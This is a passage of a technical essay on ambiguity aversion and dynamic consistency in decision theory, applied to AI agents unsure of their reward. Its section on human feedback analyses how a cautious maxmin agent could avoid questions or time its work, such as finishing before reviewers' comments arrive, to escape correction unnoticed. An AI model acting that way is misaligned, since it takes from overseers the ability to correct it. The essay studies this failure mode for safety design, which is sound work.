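With F and G, only one of the two possible pieces of news causes a problem, since learning that R3 is true leaves no uncertainty. In dilation, every possible piece of news widens the range of probabilities. Grünwald and Halpern (2014), in *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, take an example from Peter Walley. Someone tosses a fair coin twice, but the second toss may depend on the first in any way, so the two results might always match or always differ. The chance of heads on the second toss is exactly one half before the first toss, but once the first result is known, whether heads or tails, it could be anything from 0 to 1.

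Ambiguous feedback can do the same to an agent. In the earlier example with options A, B and C, suppose the designers chose between R1 and R2 by tossing a fair coin, so A is worth 50, B 40 and C 50. A reviewer then looks at a sample of the agent's work and gives a thumbs up or a thumbs down, each half the time. The agent does not know whether this reviewer's approval is a sign of R1 or R2. After a thumbs up, the weight on R1 is some number a between 0.2 and 0.8, and after a thumbs down it is 1 − a.

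Either way, the weight on R1 now runs from 0.2 to 0.8, and with that range the agent chooses B, worth 40. It could have said so before looking. It would pay up to 10 points to keep the reviewer's verdict from reaching it, so that it could do A or C and expect 50. (An agent that could commit to the 3/8 lottery between A and C would lose nothing, since the lottery is worth 50 before and after.)

Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994), in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, point out that dilation conflicts with a familiar result from Frank Ramsey and I. J. Good: an expected-utility maximizer never does worse by looking at free information before deciding. In symbols,

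Σ P(e) · max over f of EU(f given e) ≥ max over f of EU(f),

where e ranges over the possible news. The right side is what the agent gets by fixing on one option in advance, and on the left it may still do that, or pick a better option for each e. If a were known to be 0.7, for example, the averaging agent would do A after a thumbs up, for 70, and C after a thumbs down, for 62. That averages 66 instead of 50. If a were one half, the reviewer would be uninformative and the agent would still get 50.

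Grünwald and Halpern explain the maxmin agent's behaviour as a confusion between two games against a bookie who picks the weighting, a. In one game the bookie picks a before the reviewer gives a verdict, and in the other, after seeing it. The worst case for C is a = 0.8 after a thumbs up and a = 0.2 after a thumbs down. If the bookie has to pick in advance, the same value applies to both verdicts, and the agent does best to ignore the reviewer and keep its plan. Switching to B is right when the bookie picks afterwards, because the bookie can then choose the worst value for each verdict.

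The first game seems to describe human feedback better. The reviewer's habits are fixed before the verdict, whereas an agent that switches to B is guarding against a reviewer whose habits change with the verdict. But to play the first game, the agent must keep track of what it would have done after the other verdict, which consequentialism rules out.

### The dispute over sunk costs and refused information

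Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, use such cases to argue against the idea that ambiguity aversion is rational. Their test of rationality is whether people would be embarrassed by their choices once someone explained them. A preference for known odds may pass this test for a single choice, but they argue that it fails when people have to act and learn in stages, whichever principle those people give up.

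Suppose first that the agent gives up consequentialism and always carries out its plan. In Al-Najjar and Weinstein's example, restated for candidate rewards, the agent starts with the options F⁻ and G⁻. It can pay S in advance to add a point to both options under R3, which turns them into F and G. If S is 0.3, paying and doing G is worth 0.37, while F⁻ is worth 0.33, so the agent pays and plans G. If S is 0.4, paying is worth only 0.27, so the agent doesn't pay and plans F⁻.

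Now R3 turns out to be false. Whether or not the agent has paid, it faces the same choice between a point if R1 is true and a point if R2 is true. Yet it bets on R2 if it has paid and on R1 if it has not, so its choice depends on a sunk cost, which economics students are taught to ignore.

Suppose instead that the agent keeps consequentialism and does not foresee its change of mind. *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, the 2008 draft of Al-Najjar and Weinstein's critique, shows how this leads to a choice that is worse in every state. The agent can do F now, or pay 0.01 to decide between F and G later. It pays, because it expects to do G. If it then hears that R3 is false, it does F and ends up 0.01 worse off than if it had done F at once. If R3 is true, it has also wasted the 0.01.

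An agent that foresees its change of mind avoids this trap, but it gives up reward to avoid new information. Al-Najjar and Weinstein find this especially strange because the usual justification for ambiguity aversion is that the agent lacks reliable information, and such an agent should welcome more of it.

Siniscalchi replies that the agent is not averse to information. Staying ignorant gives it less information but also guarantees that it will carry out its plan, so choosing ignorance doesn't prove a dislike of information, just as choosing a risky investment with a high return doesn't prove a love of risk. Offering the agent the news together with the power to commit would show which of the two it wants. It could then commit to G and hear the news with no loss, so it would give up nothing to avoid the news. More generally, news never harms an agent that can commit, because it can commit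 to ignoring the news.

Siniscalchi adds a case in which learning whether R3 is true could be useful. Without this news, the agent must choose between F, worth 1/3, and G⁻, worth 0. With it, the agent can choose separately after each answer. Choosing G⁻ if R3 is false and F if R3 is true would score a point under R2 or R3, as G does, so this plan would be worth 2/3. But the agent cannot commit to the plan, because it will prefer F once it knows that R3 is false. It therefore chooses F in every case, which is worth 1/3, so the inability to commit exactly cancels the value of the news. In a richer example, Siniscalchi finds that the news keeps part of its value.

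He is less attached to agents that give up consequentialism, but he thinks the talk of sunk costs is partly rhetorical. The price S matters only because it determines which plan is best. If S is zero and one agent is given F and G while another is given F⁻ and G⁻, they will still bet differently after the news. The underlying complaint is that the agent considers what it would have scored under R3, which is what giving up consequentialism means.

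The two sides then disagree about whether a wish to commit needs a justification. Al-Najjar and Weinstein accept that a smoker may sensibly flush away cigarettes, because a craving does not go away on reflection. But they see a set of weightings and an updating rule as only a way of thinking about a problem, which people can change if they dislike where it leads. Siniscalchi answers that people have already had the chance to change it. If they have reconsidered and kept their preferences, he argues, the critics are only expressing their own taste for dynamic consistency. In their *Rejoinder* (2009), Al-Najjar and Weinstein credit Bewley, Gilboa and Schmeidler with exposing important weaknesses in the Bayesian approach, which does not explain what makes beliefs reasonable or how to form them. They thus accept that the ambiguity theorists raised a legitimate question, as they had in their earlier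 draft, which rejected the theorists' answer.

Siniscalchi's defence works for people, whose preferences a theorist has to accept as given, but it is weaker for an artificial agent. The agent has no long-held preferences for its designers to respect, so they need a reason for building in a rule that makes it want protection from its own later choices.

### When the news is human feedback

Agents that are uncertain about their reward seem promising largely because they may have a reason to let people correct them. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) models this with a robot that can act now, switch itself off, or wait and let a human decide whether to switch it off. Let U be the action's true value to the human, which the human knows and the robot does not, and let being off be worth 0. A rational human allows the action only if U is positive, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)] to a robot that averages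 over its uncertainty about U. This is always at least as much as acting, which is worth E[U], or switching off, which is worth 0.

A maxmin robot would wait too. Waiting scores at least as well as either alternative under each candidate reward, so its lowest expected score is at least as high as theirs. The same holds whenever feedback fully reveals the true reward. For example, if the designers were going to name the true candidate, the agent with F and G would be certain to score 1 by listening.

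The danger comes from partial answers, which are what people mostly give. This agent benefits from asking "Is it R1?" because it can do F after a yes and G after a no, scoring 1 either way. But it would give up 1/3 of a point to avoid the question "Is it R3?" An averaging agent with equal weights gains just as much from the first question and is indifferent to the second. Designers could therefore see a maxmin agent ask many questions and approve, without noticing which one it never asks. The agent can also avoid feedback without disabling the channel, for example by finishing G on Monday when comments are due on Tuesday.

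*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives two reasons why an AI agent that is uncertain what people want might still not defer to them. It might not value learning, and even if it does, it might not be certain to learn their actual preferences. The agent with F and G illustrates the first reason. The agent with the ambiguous reviewer combines the two, since it avoids the verdict because it cannot tell what the verdict means.

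If the designers are set on maxmin with prior-by-prior updating, an agent that doesn't foresee its own changes of mind may be safer. It will sometimes waste a fee and drop a good plan, but it has no motive to avoid its reviewers. Letting a more far-sighted agent lock in its plan would also remove that motive, as Siniscalchi's argument implies. But an agent locked into G would continue with G even if the designers then said that none of the three drafts was what they wanted.

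## Ways to make plans consistent again

The maxmin agent planned to do G but switched to F when it learned that R3 was false. Designers who want a cautious agent that sticks to its plans have to change either its initial weightings or how it responds to new information.

### Enlarging the set

Epstein and Schneider (2002), in *Recursive Multiple-Priors*, keep prior-by-prior updating and consequentialism, and restrict the set of weightings instead. Suppose the agent will learn whether event E happened. Its set is rectangular if, for any members m, p and p′, it also contains

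m(E) · p(· given E) + m(not E) · p′(· given not E).

In other words, the agent can take the chance of the news from one weighting and the probabilities after the news from others. Epstein and Schneider prove that an agent that obeys the maxmin axioms at every stage carries out its plans exactly when its set is rectangular and it updates prior by prior. The value of a plan is then

V = min over m of [m(E) · V(after E) + m(not E) · V(after not E)],

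so improving the plan after E never makes the whole plan worse.

The set in the F and G example, whose members are (1/3, λ, 2/3 − λ), is not rectangular. The member with λ = 2/3 makes R3 certainly false, and the member with λ = 0 makes R1 certain once R3 is ruled out. Combining the first member's weight on R3 with the second member's weights after R3 is ruled out makes R1 certain from the start, which no member of the set does. In the smallest rectangular set that contains the original one, the weight on R1 runs from 1/9 to 1. F is then worth 1/3 and G is worth 0 from the start, so the agent plans F and does F. The agent is consistent, but it has discarded the one thing it knew, that the die gave R1 a weight of 1/3.

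Epstein and Schneider discuss the same case using Ellsberg's urn and accept that the enlargement reverses the intuitive choice. They conclude that dynamic consistency is problematic in some settings. They distinguish the set of probability distributions a person considers possible from the set that represents the person's preferences, which also reflects backward reasoning. So a designer's enlarged set no longer describes the evidence.

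Whether a set is rectangular also depends on what the agent will learn. If the agent were going to learn whether R1 is true, the original set would already be rectangular, because every member gives R1 a weight of 1/3 and the members differ only in how they divide the rest. Designers therefore have to know in advance what the agent will hear, and in what order. This is easy when the uncertainty comes in steps. In one of Epstein and Schneider's examples, a number goes up or down by one each period, and the chance of going up always lies in the same interval. Any choice of such intervals determines exactly one rectangular set. People's comments on an agent's work do not follow a schedule like this.

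An agent that used the enlarged set whether or not anyone answered "Is it R3?" would have no reason to avoid the question, but only because it would already have rejected G.

### One unknown reward or a new one at every step

Rectangular sets are standard in robust planning, where an agent prepares for the worst model in a set. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, presents this as a game against an adversary and shows how rectangular sets let planners adapt the usual algorithms. Without such an assumption, according to *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026), even approximating a policy's worst-case cost is NP-hard when the effects of actions are uncertain. (Computer scientists do not expect efficient general methods for NP-hard problems.)

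When the reward is uncertain, a rectangular set lets the adversary pick a different reward in every situation. Suppose the agent works in eight towns, adds up the scores and does not randomize. Doing A in three towns and C in five earns 400 if R1 is true everywhere and 400 if R2 is true everywhere, while doing B in all eight earns 320. But an adversary that can switch rewards will use R2 in the towns with A and R1 in the towns with C. This reduces the plan with A and C to 100, so the agent chooses B everywhere to guard against the possibility that its designers meant different things in different towns.

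A programmer can introduce this adversary by accident. In *Solving Non-rectangular Reward-Robust MDPs via Frequency Regularization*, Gadot, Derman and colleagues (2023) prove that the usual step-by-step calculation, applied to a set that is not rectangular, gives the values for the smallest rectangular set containing it. They warn that a self-driving car planned this way might be too cautious to approach its destination.

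Some planners go further and take the lowest expected reward separately for each action in each situation, as does the tree-search method in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning* (Dam, Panaganti and colleagues, 2025). The agent could still expect 400 by drawing the 3/8 lottery in every town if the adversary had to pick each town's reward before the agent acted, but the lottery doesn't help if the adversary can choose after seeing the action.

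A similar gap appears when the effects of actions are uncertain. In an example from *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (2025), two routes lead to the same uncertain step. The plan benefits from one result of that step after the first route and from the opposite result after the second. An adversary that sees the route before setting the probability can push the plan below its required score, but one that must fix a single probability for both routes cannot.

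Gadot and colleagues instead limit the total distance between the true reward and its estimate, and derive the same kind of penalty as Ruan and colleagues.

With a short list of candidate rewards, the calculation is simpler still. Let d record how often the agent takes each action in each situation. If the agent knows how its actions affect the world and will learn nothing about its reward along the way, it can choose d to maximize a number t, subject to the agent earning at least t under every candidate. This is a linear program, which computers solve quickly. So for unknown rewards, ease of computation is a weak reason to accept the switching adversary. The problem is harder if the agent gets feedback partway through, because the best policy then depends on that feedback.

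### Recursive smooth and variational models

Smooth agents can change their minds too. Suppose λ is equally likely to be 0 or 2/3, and the agent uses the exponential φ with θ = 0.2. At the start, G is worth 0.67 and F is worth 0.46, so the agent prefers G. News that R3 is false is three times as likely if λ is 2/3 as if it is 0, so by Bayes' rule it raises the probability that λ is 2/3 from 1/2 to 3/4. F is then worth 0.39 and G is worth 0.26, so the agent switches from G to F.

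A recursive smooth model avoids the switch by applying the rule to one piece of news at a time:

V(now) = φ⁻¹[Σ_π μ(π) φ(Σₑ π(e) V(after e))]

Here e ranges over the possible news and π over the models. Working backwards from the later values, the agent values F at 0.50 and G at 0.38 from the start, so it plans F. A recursive variational model puts a penalty on the probabilities of the next piece of news:

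V(now) = min over m of [Σₑ m(e) V(after e) + c(m)]

Both are easy to compute, but they discard the same knowledge that the rectangular set does. *Updating preferences with multiple priors* (Hanany and Klibanoff, 2007) points out that no model that works backwards can produce both of Ellsberg's choices when news like that about R3 is still to come.

The ordinary smooth rule is consistent without this change only in a few cases. Savochkin and colleagues consider news that leaves at least two possibilities open either way. They show that the rule is then consistent only if there is no ambiguity about which news will come, there is none left after it arrives, or φ is exponential. If φ is exponential, the ranking of options after each piece of news must also not depend on how likely that news was. The F and G example fails this last condition. If λ is 0, the news that R3 is false was unlikely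 and leaves only R1. If λ is 2/3, that news was certain and R2 is more likely than R1.

A multiplier agent with one reference weighting over the candidates makes consistent plans because it obeys the sure-thing principle. But with equal reference weights, it is indifferent between F and G, because it cannot represent that it trusts R1's weight more than the other two.

### Which news the agent expects

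In *Dynamic Consistency and Ambiguity*, Hill (2019) argues that the conflict comes from a mistake about what consistency requires. A person plans for the contingencies they envisage, which may differ from those in a theorist's decision tree. Hill's example is an investor in a company running drug trials. The investor knows that the drug has a one-third chance of regular performance, but has no probabilities for good or bad performance. The company might report only whether the result was bad, publish everything, or publish nothing.

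Suppose the investor thinks the company may either report whether the result was bad or say nothing. Today's choice then corresponds to two later choices, one after the report and one after silence. If the investor would prefer one asset after the report and the other after silence, whichever asset they prefer today matches one of those later preferences. So a change of mind after the report need not make the plan inconsistent.

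Hill also proves that if the investor envisages exactly the theorist's tree, consistency requires beliefs that are essentially rectangular. Someone who makes Ellsberg's choices must then be using a different tree. On this account, a person turns down information only when accepting it would compromise other information that the person expected. For example, if the designers were about to name the true draft, the agent would be right to refuse an answer to "Is it R3?" that came in place of the full answer.

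Hill's view lets a person keep consequentialism, consistency and ambiguity aversion by narrowing what consistency covers. This works better for interpreting people than for building agents. If designers give an agent the original set and tell it that the only question will be whether R3 is true, Hill's theorem shows that these two instructions are incompatible. The designers then have to change one. If the question comes as a surprise, the agent breaks no plan by Hill's standard, but it still drops G.

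### Planning around later choices

An agent can also keep its original set of priors and prior-by-prior updating, and take its later choices as given when it plans. Epstein and Schneider note that a theory without dynamic consistency needs an account of how the conflict between a person's earlier and later selves is resolved. In this approach, the earlier self chooses first and the later self then chooses according to its own preferences.

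The far-sighted agent reasoned this way when it was willing to give up 1/3 of a point to avoid hearing about R3. The calculation is simple, but the agent gives up either its preferred plan or the information that would disrupt that plan.

### Letting the update depend on the plan

Hanany and Klibanoff give up consequentialism. They require only that, after the news, the agent's chosen plan is still the best of the available plans that would have given the same results if the news had been different. Their agent applies Bayes' rule to some of its weightings and drops the others. Which ones it keeps depends on its plan and its options.

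After the agent learns that R3 is false, the weight on R1 can range from 1/3 to 1. If the agent had planned G, it keeps only the weights up to 1/2. G is then worth 1/2 and F is worth 1/3, so it does G. If its options had been F⁻ and G⁻ and it had planned F⁻, it keeps only the weights from 1/2 upwards. F⁻ is then worth 1/2 and G⁻ is worth 0, so it does F⁻. The agent carries out its plan in both cases, which no consequentialist agent could do.

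With only the original options, a weight of exactly 1/2 permits both plans. Hanany and Klibanoff add a third option that leaves no single updated set that works for both. Let option H score 0.6 if R1 or R2 is true, and the same as the other available options if R3 is true. With F and G available, H is worth 0.6 at the start, less than G's 2/3. With F⁻ and G⁻ available, H is worth 0.2, less than F⁻'s 1/3. The original plans are therefore still best. But once R3 is ruled out, H is worth a sure 0.6. The agent must now put a weight of at most 0.4 on R1 to stay with G, but at least 0.6 to stay with F⁻.

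Two agents with the same evidence and the same remaining choices would thus hold incompatible beliefs about R1. Overseers who want to know what an agent believes could not treat its weights as a summary of the evidence without also knowing what it had planned and what else it could have done.

### Carrying forward what did not happen

Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, keeps all the weightings and makes a different correction. Each weighting p comes with a number b, which starts at 0. When the agent learns that E happened, it sets p(s) to 0 for every state s outside E. It does not scale up the remaining weights. It also adds to b whatever its plan f would have earned outside E:

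new b = b + Σ p(s) u(f(s)), summing over the states s outside E

The value of an option g is then

min over the pairs (p, b) of [Σ p(s) u(g(s)) + b], summing over the states s in E.

A final rescaling makes a sure 0 worth 0 and a sure 1 worth 1. It is the same for all options, so it does not affect the ranking.

F and G would both have scored 1 under R3, so b becomes 2/3 − λ when R3 turns out to be false:

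| λ | Weight left on R1 | Weight left on R2 | b | F | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The lowest value of F is 1/3 and the lowest value of G is 2/3, the same as before the news, so the agent does G. Under prior-by-prior updating, G was worthless at λ = 0, but here b already includes G's value under that weighting. With F⁻ and G⁻, b stays at 0 and the agent does F⁻, as it planned.

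The idea goes back to a 1993 paper by Gilboa and Schmeidler. As the economist Pires explains, they ranked options after the news E by filling in a fixed result h for the case where E did not happen, and then using the original preferences:

f ≽ g after E if and only if fEh ≽ gEh.

In the infra-Bayesian version, h is what the agent's own plan would have earned. Gilboa and Schmeidler favoured setting h to the best possible prize, so that the agent acts as if it had lost the best result because of the news. They found that this pessimistic version is equivalent to maximum-likelihood updating. That explains why the maximum-likelihood agent kept its plan to do G but not its plan to do F⁻. Under R3, F and G do earn the best score, but F⁻ and G⁻ earn nothing.

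Carrying value forward also prevents the trouble with the ambiguous reviewer, whose thumbs up might indicate either R1 or R2. Suppose the agent plans to do C whatever the verdict, and the verdict is a thumbs up. If a is the weight on R1 after a thumbs up, C earns 40 − 30a from this half of the plan and would have earned 10 + 30a from the other half, so the total is 50 for every a. Switching to B would earn 20 from this half, for a total of 30 + 30a, which could be as low as 36, so the agent stays with C. If it had planned to do A after both verdicts, it would have stayed with A by the same calculation.

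The agent therefore has to know what it would have done after a verdict it never received. Storing this takes little memory, only one number per weighting, but the agent is no longer consequentialist. According to Savochkin and colleagues, preferences that keep to maxmin plans in this way usually no longer have the maxmin form. Hanany and Klibanoff's agent still has that form because they require consistency only for the chosen plan, not for the ranking of all the others.

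### An infra-Bayesian agent on bandits

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents the first working agent of this kind. The agent chooses repeatedly between a few actions. Its update is linear, so it needs to store only the corners of its set. When given a single weighting over the possible environments, it behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent on four test problems.

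Another test used a two-armed bandit problem, in which the agent repeatedly chooses between two arms of a slot machine. The first arm paid 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown mechanism reset both probabilities at every step. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulled the second arm, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4. Each Bayesian agent in the comparison was certain of one pair of extreme values for the two probabilities, and some of these agents pulled the first arm. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also have chosen the second arm. The infra-Bayesian agent would stay with the second arm even if the first one kept paying more.

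They also tried Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor has already guessed what the agent will do. In their version, a transparent box held $1, and a closed box held $10 if the predictor expected the agent to take only the closed box. Taking only the closed box is best if the predictor is right more than 55% of the time, and the agent chose correctly on both sides of this threshold. The agent knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn.

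In the most informative test, one arm gave a reward 70% of the time and the other 30%, and the agent did not know which was which. In risky worlds, the arm that gave rewards more often was also a trap, with a small chance of losing the agent 1,000 points. The infra-Bayesian agent did not assign any probability to the world being risky, while the Bayesian agents started with a probability of either 99% or 1%. Regret is how much less expected reward an agent got than it would have with the best policy for the true world.

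| Worlds that are risky | Agent | Median regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |

Caution helped greatly when the prior was badly wrong, but hurt performance a lot when the danger was rare. In a safe world, the arms differ by 0.4 per pull, so a regret of 39.6 means the agent pulled the worse arm 99 times.

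A Bayesian agent with a less extreme prior might have done as well. The published figures imply that each pull of the trapped arm loses 9.6 points on average in a risky world. If a Bayesian agent knew which arm gave more reward and looked one pull ahead, it would avoid the trapped arm as long as it gave the risky world a probability above 4%. The experiment did not include such an agent. It shows that worst-case reasoning protects against a prior that is almost certain and wrong, but a designer could also avoid that problem by not giving the agent such a prior.

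### Learning when part of the world is unpredictable

An infra-Bayesian agent can learn more than that test suggests. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) gives the example of a household robot. Fixed probabilities describe fairly well how the robot moves and how the objects it handles behave, but the robot may have only a set of possible distributions for the people around it. A hypothesis in the paper's framework describes the predictable part without assigning exact probabilities to the rest.

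In a robust bandit, each hypothesis assigns a set of distributions to each action. On every round the learner picks an action, and an adversary picks any distribution that the true hypothesis allows. The learner then sees an outcome. Its regret after T rounds is

T · V\* − E[total reward],

where V\* is the most it could guarantee per round if it knew the true hypothesis. If regret grows no faster than √T, the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. A hundred times as many rounds then brings only about ten times as much regret.

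Kosoy proved a bound of this order in 2024 for a large class of linear problems. Appel and Kosoy improved the bound's dependence on the dimension of the hypothesis class from quadratic to linear. They also proved a bound for tasks of several steps. With S situations, A actions, H steps per episode and T episodes, it is H√(S³AT), up to logarithmic factors, while the previous bound grew with T^(2/3). Their learner also does well when nobody is working against it, because it earns about as much as the best guarantee available under any true hypothesis. Their algorithm is not computationally efficient.

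In October 2026, Kosoy and Pathak found an efficient algorithm for a special case (*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*). In this case, the actions and outcomes are points in two balls, the reward is linear, and each hypothesis is a set of linear equations linking the action to the average outcome. The algorithm runs in polynomial time with regret of order √T, apart from logarithmic factors, and no learner can do better than √T in the worst case. They also show that several small generalizations are NP-hard.

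In a simpler version of their algorithm, which has regret of order T^(2/3), the learner keeps a region of average outcomes that it considers possible, and repeats one action for a block of rounds at a time. If the region allows no outcome for some action, the learner tries that action. Otherwise, it picks the action with the best worst case within the region. If the average outcome of the block falls outside the region, the learner enlarges the region to include it. Since the region begins small, the learner is optimistic about which hypothesis is true, although it is pessimistic about what the adversary will do. It rarely has to enlarge the region, and the average outcomes soon stay within it.

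### From unknown environments to unknown rewards

All these bounds assume that the learner knows its reward function. It may not know what an action will lead to, but once it sees the outcome, it knows how much reward it received. An agent unsure whether its true reward function is R1 or R2 does not know this, and more rounds help only if something in the outcomes depends on which one is true.

Designers could supply the missing score by rating every outcome. The rating would be part of the outcome, and the agent would know that its reward was the rating, so the bounds would apply. But the bounds would guarantee only good ratings, and if people rate the pictures of smiling faces highly by mistake, the agent will learn to put up more of them. Treating the ratings only as evidence about the reward avoids this problem, but then the agent does not observe its reward and the bounds do not apply.

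The infra-Bayesian update carries over, as the F and G example shows, provided the candidate rewards share a common scale, including its zero point. Subtracting one point from every score under R3 doesn't change which actions are best under R3, but it turns F and G into F⁻ and G⁻. The agent then does F⁻ instead of G, even after the designers have told it that R3 is false. The choice between the two remaining rewards therefore still depends on R3's zero point. Hanany and Klibanoff's agent has the same problem, since its plan also depends on the scores under R3. The problem cannot arise when the environment is unknown and the reward is known, because a point is then worth the same in every state. An agent that updates prior by prior at least stops depending on R3's scale once it has ruled R3 out.

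## Whether ambiguity aversion is rational or a bias

Most ambiguity-averse rules began as attempts to fit the choices people make in Ellsberg's problems. Those choices are common, but that doesn't make them sensible, since many people also make the same mistakes in arithmetic. Before building ambiguity aversion into an agent, it is worth asking what causes it in people and whether anyone can defend it.

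### How people treat unknown odds

Trautmann and van de Kuilen's 2015 survey of the experiments reports that people avoid unknown odds mainly when they have a reasonable chance of winning something. When a gain is unlikely, or when the bet is about losing money, they often prefer unknown odds. In Hill's example, Ellsberg's two urns have ten colours instead of two. A bet on one colour from the known urn wins only 10% of the time, and people tend to bet on the unknown urn.

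This pattern is hard to reconcile with the view that human ambiguity aversion is prudence. A maxmin chooser would also avoid the unknown urn with ten colours, because it might contain no balls of the chosen colour. A prudent person would also be especially wary of unknown odds when there was something to lose. A simpler explanation for part of the pattern is that people judge vague chances to be closer to the middle than they are, so a vague chance of about 10% feels larger and one of about 90% feels smaller.

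The amount of aversion also varies between experiments. Charness, Karni and Levin let people choose which events to bet on in *Ambiguity attitudes and social interactions* (2013). A large majority were neutral about ambiguity, many others chose incoherently, and only a few avoided or sought ambiguity.

### Ambiguity and two-stage lotteries

Halevy (2007), in *Ellsberg Revisited*, tested whether people who dislike unknown odds also mishandle known ones. He used four urns, each with ten balls that could be red or black:

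| Urn | Contents |
|---|---|
| 1 | Five red and five black |
| 2 | Unknown mixture |
| 3 | A ticket drawn from 11, numbered 0 to 10, sets the number of red balls |
| 4 | All red or all black, with equal chances |

A bet on either colour has a one-half chance of winning with urns 1, 3 and 4. For urns 3 and 4, working this out means multiplying the chances at the two stages and adding up the results, which economists call reducing a compound lottery. Only urn 2 is ambiguous. The 142 subjects picked their own colours, so they had little reason to fear that someone had stacked an urn against them. They then named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. If a randomly drawn offer was higher than that price, they sold the bet for the offer, and otherwise they kept it. A winning bet paid $2 to most subjects and $20 to the rest.

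| | Same price for urns 1, 3 and 4 | Different prices among urns 1, 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Same price for urns 1 and 2 | 22 | 6 |
| Different prices for urns 1 and 2 | 1 | 113 |

In its usual form, maxmin expected utility describes someone who handles known odds correctly and undervalues only the ambiguous urn, but at most one of Halevy's 142 subjects fits that description.

The result suggests that ambiguity aversion comes from poor arithmetic. People may think of the unknown urn as a two-stage lottery, and they misjudge two-stage lotteries even when they know all the odds. Halevy concludes only that a theory describing ambiguity aversion should also account for the failure to reduce compound lotteries. In one common pattern of failure, people valued urns 1 and 4 equally but urn 3 differently. In another, they valued an urn less the more its outcome depended on the first stage.

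Later experiments found a looser connection between attitudes to ambiguity and attitudes to compound lotteries. In *Experiments on compound risk in relation to simple risk and to ambiguity*, most ambiguity-neutral participants failed to reduce compound lotteries. Almost a quarter of those who did reduce them were not ambiguity-neutral, and all of this group were among the more quantitatively sophisticated participants. *Ellsberg Re-revisited* (2016), which tested students and policy makers, found that attitudes to ambiguity were much more closely tied to attitudes to compound lotteries when the second layer of uncertainty was subjective than when it was objective.

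The quantitatively sophisticated subjects could do the sums and still treated the two kinds of odds differently, so poor arithmetic can't be the whole explanation. Even a perfect correlation would only have shown where people's preferences come from. That would weaken a defence of ambiguity aversion based on how many people share it, but critics would still have to answer a defence based on reasons.

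### Savage's argument and the reconsideration test

Savage illustrates the sure-thing principle with a businessman who is thinking of buying a property and believes the next presidential election will affect its value. He would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and also if he knew the Democrat would. Savage concludes that he should buy even though he doesn't know who will win.

Hill shows how the principle rules out the usual choices with two urns by considering one ball drawn from each. If the balls are the same colour, a bet on red does equally well with either urn, so these cases should not affect the choice. If the colours differ, a bet on red from either urn wins exactly when a bet on black from the other wins. Someone who prefers the known urn for red must therefore prefer the unknown urn for black, but most people don't.

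One reply is that dividing a bet into cases can throw away information. A bet on red from the known urn can win in combination with either a red or a black draw from the unknown urn. Nobody knows the chance of either combination, but the two chances always add up to one half. Someone who evaluates each case separately ignores this known total.

This explains why an intelligent person might break the principle, but the behavior is still odd, as Savage's example of the businessman shows. An ambiguity-averse person can prefer the same option whichever piece of news they hear, but a different one before hearing it, as happened with the ambiguous reviewer.

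Gilboa proposes to settle whether a choice is rational by showing people an analysis of it. If they then want to choose differently, the original choice was irrational for them. Gilboa and colleagues define subjective rationality in a similar way.

Ambiguity aversion gets a mixed result on this test. Savage himself kept to Ellsberg's pattern after reconsidering it. But the students in Kuzmics and colleagues' experiment were much less likely to bet on white when they had watched both videos and could commit to the coin. People may therefore be more willing to give up ambiguity aversion when offered a better bet than when shown an axiom.

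An advantage of the test is that it doesn't let a theorist call people irrational for violating an axiom they have understood and rejected. But it is rather lenient, because someone who cannot follow the analysis will pass. It also doesn't help a person who finds both the axiom and their original choice convincing.

### Elga's two bets

People in this debate often claim both that a rational person may have a range of probabilities instead of a single number and that unknown odds should make people cautious. One can accept either claim without the other. Someone who uses alpha-maxmin with α = 1/2 has a range but gives the best and worst cases equal weight. Someone who uses the smooth rule has a precise belief about which model is right and is cautious anyway.

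Elga (2010) argues against the first claim in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, though he admits it is tempting. To show why, he imagines a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. It would be strange to say that the chance of toothpaste coming next is exactly 54%. A range such as 10% to 80% seems to fit the evidence better.

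Now suppose that someone has this range for rain tomorrow and receives offers of two bets, one immediately after the other:

| | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| Dry bet | lose $10 | win $15 |
| Rain bet | win $15 | lose $10 |
| Both bets | gain $5 | gain $5 |

The person knows that both offers are coming, learns nothing about the weather between them, cares only about money and values every dollar equally. Elga's main premise is that refusing both bets would be irrational, because taking both is certain to earn $5.

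A person with a precise probability p of rain never refuses both bets, because at least one of them is always worth more than zero. The dry bet is worth 15 − 25p, which is positive if p is below 0.6, and the rain bet is worth 25p − 10, which is positive if p is above 0.4. But if p can be anything from 0.1 to 0.8, the dry bet is worth between −5 and 12.5, and the rain bet between −7.5 and 10. E-admissibility and maximality then permit the person to refuse each bet, and so to refuse both.

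Elga looks for a rule that forbids refusing both bets but still gives the range a role in decisions. One candidate is to act on the midpoint, 45%. A ticket that pays $100 if it rains would then be worth exactly $45, and someone who accepts such an exact price has little reason to object to an exact probability.

Under another candidate rule, acting narrows the person's range of probabilities. Refusing the dry bet would leave only probabilities of rain of 60% or more, so the person would then take the rain bet. But by the same rule, putting on a rain poncho could make someone confident of rain, even though choosing what to wear is no evidence about the weather.

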